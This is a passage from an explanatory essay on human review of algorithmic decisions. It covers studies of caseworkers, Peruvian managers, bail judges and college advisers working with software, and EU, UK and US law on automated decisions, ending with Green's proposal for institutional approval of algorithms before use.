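The override rate depends on how unequal the gains are. Pokharel and colleagues compared several distributions of gains for the case of two periods and one override. The chance of overriding in the first period was about 33% with a half-normal distribution, in which very large benefits hardly ever occur, 30% with an exponential distribution, and 20% with one in which a few households benefit enormously. A caseworker who occasionally sees a family in mortal danger has more reason to keep the override in reserve.

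The model leaves out the time it takes to find out whether an override would bring a gain. The caseworker who has four minutes for each benefit claim gets 120 claims in an eight-hour day, and accepting every fraud score takes her two hours. Each disagreement takes 13 more minutes than acceptance does, so the other six hours are enough for at most 27 overrides. She can reach 27 only if every file she examines has a wrong score, because ten of the 13 minutes go on reading letters and bank statements, which she has to do before she knows whether the score is wrong. She therefore has to limit how many files she examines, and must choose which to open from what she sees on the first screen.

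Pokharel and colleagues expect that a caseworker who sees only an unreliable sign of the gain could still follow a threshold rule based on the gain she expects, assuming she interprets the sign correctly.

### Shelter and housing in St Louis

Pokharel and colleagues studied records from homelessness services in St Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool or written formula, and so no recommendation to override. The researchers therefore trained a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reproduce the usual placements, and counted any departure from the tree as an override. By this measure, about 21% of placements were overrides.

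Caseworkers were more likely to override the tree in favour of whichever service had recently freed up places. When the tree assigned a household to transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send it to a shelter instead were 19% lower if 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher if 5.7 more than usual had left the shelters. (Each increase is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.) Overrides into transitional housing were more likely after extra departures from that housing and less likely after extra departures from shelters, although the link with openings in transitional housing was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

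In the model, an opening lowers the threshold by making an override easier. But the results also fit the simpler explanation that people are less strict when there is more to give away, and Pokharel and colleagues accept that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Overrides also varied by day and month. Their odds were 24% higher on Mondays than between Tuesday and Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. A worker might use overrides early if waiting is unlikely to bring a much better case. Pokharel and colleagues warn that these results only describe when caseworkers departed from the usual pattern. Fewer staff work at weekends, and a household that has waited until Monday may be worse off than a typical weekday case, which could raise the override rate even if caseworkers weren't rationing overrides.

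The model supports a Monday peak in overrides only weakly. In the two-period examples, the worker was slightly more likely to override in the first period than in the second under just one distribution, in which all households benefit by nearly the same amount.

Nobody recorded the caseworkers' routine, so some of the "overrides" may be cases that the decision tree predicted badly. The override rate fell to 18.8% when the researchers used a more flexible model as the baseline. The records also did not directly measure how much each household gained from an override, so this analysis of timing cannot settle whether the overrides were good.

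### What managers know about their staff

A person can improve on software if she knows something relevant that is missing from its data and uses that knowledge well. Managers who work with the same staff every day probably know such things. In an experiment at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, software took over a decision that managers had made.

OEFA's legal analysts prepare sanctions against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. The agency normally has nine months to finish a case after notifying the firm of the charges, and must drop the case if it runs out of time. Team leaders used to assign cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog. It hired dozens of temporary analysts and, with a consultant's help, built an algorithm to assign the cases.

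*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the change, with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The algorithm first drew up case lists for all the analysts. For a control group of 39 analysts, the agency erased the lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit. The other 56 analysts received the algorithm's lists. Some cases also carried suggested completion dates, which analysts were free to ignore. The agency chose these cases at random, except that 34 of the 56 analysts with the algorithm's lists saw dates for all their cases.

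Across both groups, analysts completed 40.4% of the cases by the end of 2023. After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that algorithmic assignment reduced timely completion by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 42 of the 833 cases on the algorithm's lists. Suggested dates increased timely completion by about 4 points. Before the experiment, they had registered a prediction that the algorithm would speed up the work.

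Neither estimate is precise. The 5-point loss has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points. Without the adjustments for analysts and cases, the estimate was 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which could easily be chance. The researchers also randomly reassigned the labels "manager" and "algorithm" among the analysts in each economic sector 1,000 times, and chance alone produced such a large effect, in either direction, in about 7% of the trials (p = 0.07). The estimate for suggested dates was 4.4 points, with a standard error of 2.4.

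The algorithm's design suggests why it might have done worse. It shuffled the cases within each sector, divided them evenly among the analysts, and calculated which cases each analyst had time for. It repeated this 100 times, and the agency used the version with the most cases scheduled to finish by the end of the year. The expected time for a case depended on its sector and complexity, but the algorithm had no data on which analysts wrote well, knew the sector's case law or coped with pressure. It drew up some of the lists before the agency had hired the people who would receive them.

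Managers had more information than the algorithm. In the managers' group, analysts with more than the median five years of legal experience were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case. On the algorithm's lists, the difference was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. Ferreira and Cermeño León think that losing this match between complex cases and experienced analysts slowed the work.

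That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In one analysis, the algorithm's disadvantage was almost entirely in complex cases, but in another, with slightly different adjustments, the difference between complex and simple cases was not statistically significant. Experienced analysts were also no more likely than others to finish on time once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Managers may have been matching people to cases based on something that isn't in the agency's records, which would be hard for a study to show.

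Some features of the experiment's design may have favoured the managers. They had to consider only 39 analysts instead of the whole department, so they could give each one more thought. Before the work began, the agency dropped seven of the 46 lists meant for managers but only two of the 58 algorithmic ones. The experiment also took place during a rush with many new staff, when knowing people's abilities may have mattered more than usual. Managers could not override the algorithm's lists, so the results do not show how well the algorithm would have worked as a source of recommendations.

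The suggested dates left everyone's discretion intact, and their effect appeared mainly in the managers' group. Analysts there were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish a dated case than an undated one from the same list, compared with half a point in the algorithm's group, although this difference could also be due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from analysts putting off undated cases. The researchers found no sign that either change affected fines or appeal outcomes, but they could observe these only for cases that had progressed far enough.

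### Judges who do worse than the software

The Peruvian managers probably knew something useful and acted on it. Bail judges also know things that a risk score leaves out, but most judges in a large American city made worse decisions by departing from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a court where judges decide which defendants to release before trial. For each defendant, the judge sees a report that recommends release or detention and gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. By law, judges may consider only these two risks.

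It is hard to tell whether an override was a mistake. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can find out whether he would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues could address this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. A lenient judge releases almost everyone with a low score, and how those defendants behave gives a good idea of what similar defendants detained by a stricter judge would have done if released. The researchers used this pattern across judges to estimate how often defendants below any given score would miss court or be arrested again.

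They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the 70% with the lowest scores had been released. Otherwise a strict judge would have looked skilful merely because she released fewer defendants.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

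The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. The two groups of judges also had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The groups differed in how well they used information that the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded data alone. The better judges outperformed the second algorithm's version of their decisions, so the other information they used was helpful. The remaining judges did worse than the version predicted for them, so they would have improved by following their usual pattern and ignoring everything else they noticed about a defendant.

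The weaker judges, for instance, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, without detectably reducing misconduct. In the researchers' survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones attached more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

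These results depend on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, although several methods gave similar results. Some judges might also care more about new crimes than about missed hearings, but the findings were similar when the researchers looked at each separately. A judge who pursued an aim the law does not allow, such as sparing young parents from jail, would count as unskilled in this study even if she predicted misconduct perfectly.

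Judges may also respond to how a decision will look. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, because a judge who releases someone against advice has nobody to share the blame with if it goes wrong.

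The bail study shows how hard it would be for an agency to identify its best decision-makers and let only them override the software. Seniority and override rates do not reveal who they are, and a fair comparison requires many cases per person, near-random assignment and a clear outcome. If a welfare office gave its difficult claims to its most trusted caseworker, for example, her record would look worse than her colleagues'.

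### Comparing people with a score and people without one

The bail study compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) instead compares human decisions made with and without real-time support from an algorithm, using a randomised trial of child-protection workers who were deciding which reports to investigate. The trial had 4,681 observations.

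Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, especially among disadvantaged groups, and admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Workers shifted their investigations towards children more likely to come to harm. The agency also surveilled Black children less. These outcomes are more informative than changes in investigation rates, because an agency can investigate more high-scoring families without making any child safer.

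The trial and the bail study are compatible because they make different comparisons. Suppose that workers alone would identify 50 of 100 children in danger, workers with a score 60, and the score alone 65. A trial that gave the score to half of the workers would show that it helped them identify ten more children. A comparison with the score alone would show that five fewer children were identified when workers used their discretion. An agency needs the first result when deciding whether to buy a tool, and the second when deciding whether staff may override a tool it already has.

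Grimon and Mills provide good evidence that a score can improve people's decisions, but their main comparison does not show how much people's judgment added beyond the score. Child-protection workers may add more than most bail judges do, because they read the new allegation, which the score in Douglas County, for example, did not use.

### What college advisers learned from students

College advisers are unusually well placed to learn things that are not in a database. At Georgia State University, five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with about 520 students over four years, or roughly ten per student. A platform reviewer rarely has time to gather new facts, but she may understand a dialect or a local joke that the software misreads.

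The meetings were part of a randomised trial that began with the students who entered in 2016. The treatment group got software that flagged students at academic risk, regular reviews of their degree plans, and advisers who contacted them when something seemed wrong. After four years these students had earned an average of six more credits than the control group, and their average grade was 0.16 points higher. After six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 institutions in the trial with significant benefits. The trial tested the whole package, so it could not show whether the advisers' judgment, the software or the extra attention produced the benefits.

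In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the advisers' role. They counted an action as "expertly targeted" only if it helped the student, the adviser chose it because of information the software lacked, and that information made it work better. Advising every student to take an easy course might raise grades, but it would not count, because the adviser would not need to know anything about the student.

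Advisers had recorded what they did at each meeting by choosing from a list of 20 types of action, such as recommending a schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers paired students whose enrolment records were nearly identical and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within the pairs. If an action had no connection with later results beyond what the records could explain, the swapped data should have matched those results about as well as the real data did. For five of the 20 types, the real data matched significantly better. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, so Schechtman and colleagues estimated that 67% of the advisers' actions may have been expertly targeted.

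The word "potentially" matters because the estimate counts every action of a type that passed the test, even if the adviser chose some of them out of habit. The researchers also proved that such data can never establish expert targeting without further assumptions, because different causes can produce the same pattern. For example, students who already planned to return next term may have been more likely to ask for a recommended schedule. The schedule would then predict their return without having caused it.

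Three of the five types of advice were associated with lower grades. Students whom advisers told to correct their schedules, make an appointment or deal with problems in progressing through their degree tended to do worse that term than others with similar records. The advice may have harmed them, but it seems more likely that advisers gave it because they had noticed these students were having trouble.

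Another difficulty is that the old risk predictions were unavailable, so the researchers matched students on what they assumed the software could use, which was information from enrolment such as school grades, test scores and family finances. An adviser could therefore pass the test by responding to a course that a student had failed last term, even though an early-warning system could easily have included that failure. The 67% may partly reflect recent information rather than information that only a person could obtain.

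The advisers' written comments are better evidence that they learned things in conversation. The comments mention money worries, career plans and family circumstances, and sometimes how these affected the advice. In a case based on a real one, a student explained that a medical condition prevented them from walking long distances. The adviser helped put together a schedule of suitable courses in classrooms close to one another, and the student got high grades that term.

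## What the law requires of human review

Georgia State's advisers met students because the university chose to pay for the meetings. Other organisations have a legal duty to provide human review, in which a person examines a decision that software has made or proposed. The extent of the duty depends mainly on whether the organisation is a public agency or a platform, and on which country's law applies.

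### From notice to court

Suppose an agency stops a woman's housing benefit, and on the same day a platform closes the account through which a man sells second-hand furniture. Both want to know what happened and why, and to have someone reconsider it. Their rights at each step are roughly these:

| Step | Agency in the EU | Large platform in the EU | Benefits agency in the US | Platform in the US |
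|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | National law requires it | Digital Services Act requires it | Constitution requires it | Company decides |
| Reasons | National law usually requires them | Act requires them, including any use of software | Constitution requires them | Company decides |
| Human involvement | Privacy law restricts fully automated decisions | Same privacy law, and staff must supervise complaints | An official holds a hearing | Company decides |
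| Appeal | Objection, then usually a tribunal or court | Free complaint, then an outside body | Hearing before or after payments stop | Company decides |
| Court review | Court can annul the decision | Court can enforce the contract and the Act | Court can overturn the decision | Most claims fail |

Most of the agencies' duties come from administrative law that is older than the software, while platforms' duties in Europe are recent. The Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires a platform that removes a post or closes an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule and facts behind the decision and disclose whether software found the case or decided it. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Under Article 20, the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means,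 and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules.

The ban on automation covers only complaints, so software may still make the first decision alone. In the earlier example of the lowered threshold, software removed 1,600 posts a day that a reviewer would have kept. If one in twenty of their authors complained, a person would look at 80 of the posts and the other 1,520 would stay down.

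"Supervise" is also a fairly weak word. A platform could have a language model draft its replies and an employee approve 200 of them an hour, which leaves her 18 seconds for each. The Act sets no minimum review time, and it is unclear whether a regulator would accept this arrangement.

If the furniture seller's complaint fails, he can go to court or to a certified dispute-settlement body, whose decision does not bind the platform. A court reviewing the woman's case can ask whether the agency applied the benefits statute correctly, while a court hearing his case would mostly ask whether the platform had followed the Act and the terms it wrote itself.

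### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both agencies and companies. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stopping someone's housing benefit has a legal effect. Removing a joke from a social network probably does not affect its author enough for the rule to apply, but closing an account that provides his income might.

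In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for organisations to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The word "solely" seems to allow this. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman whom the court called OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked to see her data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that its customers made the actual decisions.

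The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If SCHUFA had not been the decision-maker, as it argued, it would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

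Public agencies will usually rely on a law that authorises their automated decisions. According to the judgment, such a law must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result.

A similar argument could apply to welfare scores. Polish clerks had the formal power to change profiles but changed fewer than one in a hundred, so a court following SCHUFA might have treated the profile as the decision. But the outcome in SCHUFA depended on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An agency whose staff reject a fifth of its scores could argue that they are only advice, and the court set no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. In SCHUFA, a separate company also supplied the score. An agency that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap in protection that worried the court is smaller.

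The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change, argues that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states left the change out. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, and Article 22 stays as it is until those negotiations produce a new law.

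### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would address most of the problems of the caseworker with four minutes per claim, and "support" might include more time.

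But neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for benefits systems on 2 August 2026. Less than four weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months. The timetable now looks like this:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, mainly on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent |
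| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for high-risk systems built into regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists systems used in employment, education and migration among the stand-alone systems with the 2027 date. The 2030 deadline could matter a good deal for welfare, because an agency that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply if it does not significantly change the system's design.

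The duty already in force that comes closest to human review concerns AI literacy, meaning what staff know about the systems they use. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that this duty still applies, but the July amendment weakened it by requiring organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, rather than to ensure that their staff have it.

Some of the software in earlier examples will probably never come under Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary content moderation. Its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the Dutch student-grant system would probably be outside the Act altogether.

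### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules therefore still apply when an employee approves results without looking at them.

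The rules have loosened, and an organisation may now let software make significant decisions in most cases. Restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data, which benefits agencies often use. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

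The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that human involvement is or is not meaningful in certain kinds of case.

In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls for a reviewer who understands the system's logic and limits, considers the relevant facts, and has the authority to change the decision before it affects anyone. The reviewer must consider each person's case. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

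The ICO does not count designing the system or merely entering the data as meaningful involvement. The system designers and form processors in the Dutch student-grant system would therefore both fail this test.

In the draft, the ICO thinks software does not make a decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This could leave a large gap, because a broad reading might exempt a program that refuses benefits to everyone with savings above a fixed limit. However, the ICO also lists refusing a benefit among decisions with a legal effect.

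The Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their rules on automation do not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being" to accept, reject or influence it. The caseworker with four minutes would meet this standard, because they have that opportunity in every case.

The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

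### Hearings for claimants, freedom for platforms

The contrast between agencies and platforms is greatest in the United States. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The state has to give them notice and reasons, and let them present evidence and question witnesses against them. An impartial official must then decide based on the evidence presented at the hearing. These rights come from the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take away someone's property without "due process of law".

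Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest in the payments against the government's interest, including the cost of additional procedures. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce errors and how much another safeguard would help. Under this test, an inaccurate program strengthens the case for a hearing before payments stop. If a program wrongly stops 2,000 out of 10,000 payments, earlier hearings could prevent far more harm than if it wrongly stops 20.

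Neither judgment requires a person to make the initial decision. The state may let software pick out the woman's claim, as long as an official hears her side at the stage the Constitution requires.

Due process binds the government, so the furniture seller cannot demand a hearing from a private platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also shields platforms, and users such as volunteer moderators, from most lawsuits over what other people post and over decisions to remove it. A platform can therefore send appeals to a person or to another program, or offer no appeal.

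In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and required them to explain removals to users. The Texas law also required an appeal process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the disputes over both laws back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws might cover. The majority still said that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it chooses and arranges posts under its own content rules. It did not decide whether the requirement to explain removals was constitutional, which depends on whether it would unduly burden the platforms' expression. A state law requiring a person to review every removal would probably also be challenged as an undue burden.

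In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment would still protect a removal if a platform's owners had left it to an AI model to determine what was "hateful". The court has not settled this. If judges doubt that such a removal expresses anyone's view, a company that replaces reviewers with language models, as Meta is doing, may weaken its constitutional defence.

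### Green's case against human oversight

The European and British rules on human review depend on people being able to catch the software's mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official materials on human oversight of government algorithms, and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 relied on staff having discretion to depart from the software's output, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

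Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. The ban also does not affect many of the most disputed systems, because judges and child-welfare workers already make the final decisions. Those workers have discretion, but they often reject the systems' good advice and accept their bad advice. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

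None of the policies calling for meaningful oversight defined the term. Under these policies, reviewers were typically supposed to understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much. But studies have found that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that automation bias persists after training. Green also sees a contradiction in an agency buying software because it predicts better than the staff, then expecting the staff to check its predictions.

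His clearest example of muddled reasoning is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that is never allowed to change a sentence is useless, and if it does change sentences, the judge's discretion has not kept its influence out.

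Green's more serious charge is that human oversight makes poor systems look acceptable. When critics complain that a tool is inaccurate or unfair, its owners can reply that a person makes the decision. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people worried about it.

The person making the decision may then take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the human investigation. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated more carefully, but he had not chosen to use a tool known to be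 less accurate on Black faces in a city where most residents are Black.

### Would better conditions make review work?

An agency might reply that Green has described badly organised review, and that reviewers would catch more mistakes if they had enough time, authority, training and information. Some later evidence supports this. In one trial, child-protection workers with a risk score prevented more injuries than workers without one. In Allegheny County, staff who could open the original records noticed some of the faulty scores. Green also accepts that design can help, and cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice.

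The bail judges' results count against this reply. The judges had legal training, the authority to depart from the recommendation and information the algorithm lacked, but most did worse than the algorithm. These conditions may be necessary for good review, but a reviewer also has to know which of the additional facts matter.

Good conditions for review are also expensive. If the caseworker with four minutes per claim read every file properly, one day's 120 claims would take her 22 hours, not counting the time to write a justification for any disagreement. The agency would need almost three caseworkers to do the same work, and it is unlikely to hire them if it bought the software to save money on staff.

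Green's argument seems strongest where the reviewer has only the information the software used. It is weaker where the person affected can add information, as at a *Goldberg* hearing, where a claimant might explain that the money in her account belongs to her sister. A hearing can also have value beyond accuracy, because people may care about being heard even when they lose. Green answers that a right to ask for review leaves it to people the decision has already harmed to seek that review, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so.

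Even excellent review of individual cases can leave a faulty system in place, as the appeals against Robodebt did. More accurate review would also not resolve objections to a system's purpose, such as the view that the police should not use facial recognition at all.

### Approval before use

Green therefore proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which the main check comes before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing. Some uses, including facial recognition by the police, would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on rigorous tests and whether outsiders can inspect it.

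Software could make a decision largely alone if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without the algorithm. In mixed cases, people would also decide without it unless research showed that it improved their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on human oversight would have to show that the oversight works. He suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and monitoring once it is introduced. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency used the algorithm on anyone. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

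The proposal gives responsibility to the people who make most of the choices. A police chief who had signed a public report defending a facial recognition system would find it harder to blame a detective for its errors. But a busy council can approve a report mechanically, just as a busy caseworker can approve a score. Elected bodies also make mistakes, as the Dutch inquiry found when it criticised parliament over the childcare benefits scandal. And an experiment on accuracy might not show that a method is unlawful.

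Institutional oversight would also be hard to extend to platforms. A company has no electorate to approve its moderation software, and after *Moody*, an American law requiring such approval would be constitutionally doubtful.

### Testing one decision

To judge whether a particular review was real in a system already in use, it helps to ask whether the reviewer could have reached a different result and whether that result would have taken effect.

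Suppose the caseworker with four minutes per claim works in Britain. Software detects a £3,000 deposit in a man's bank account and recommends suspending his housing support. The money is a loan for his mother's funeral, as he explained in a letter two weeks ago. The caseworker has full authority to reject the recommendation, but her first screen shows only the deposit, and she confirms the suspension.

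She could not realistically have reached another result without reading the letter, and she did not have the ten minutes to read it. Under the ICO's draft criteria, she had authority but did not take the relevant facts into account, so the suspension would probably count as solely automated, even though her name is on it. The man would then be entitled to the Act's safeguards. An agency that disciplined her for missing the letter would be doing what Green describes in Detroit.

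Other people's arrangements can deprive a genuine review of much of its effect. Suppose the agency puts the letter on the first screen, and she rejects the proposal. If the payment system has already suspended the claim overnight and a supervisor takes three weeks to release the money, the man may still miss his rent. If the software has no field for recording that the £3,000 was a loan, it may flag the same deposit again next month.

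An agency could check for both problems. It could add copies of old cases with known errors to caseworkers' queues, without affecting anyone's payments, and count how many of the errors the caseworkers caught. For real cases, it could use payment records to measure how long corrections took to reach claimants.

A reviewer can pass this test and still decide badly. The bail judges, for example, could have decided almost any case differently, and their decisions took effect.
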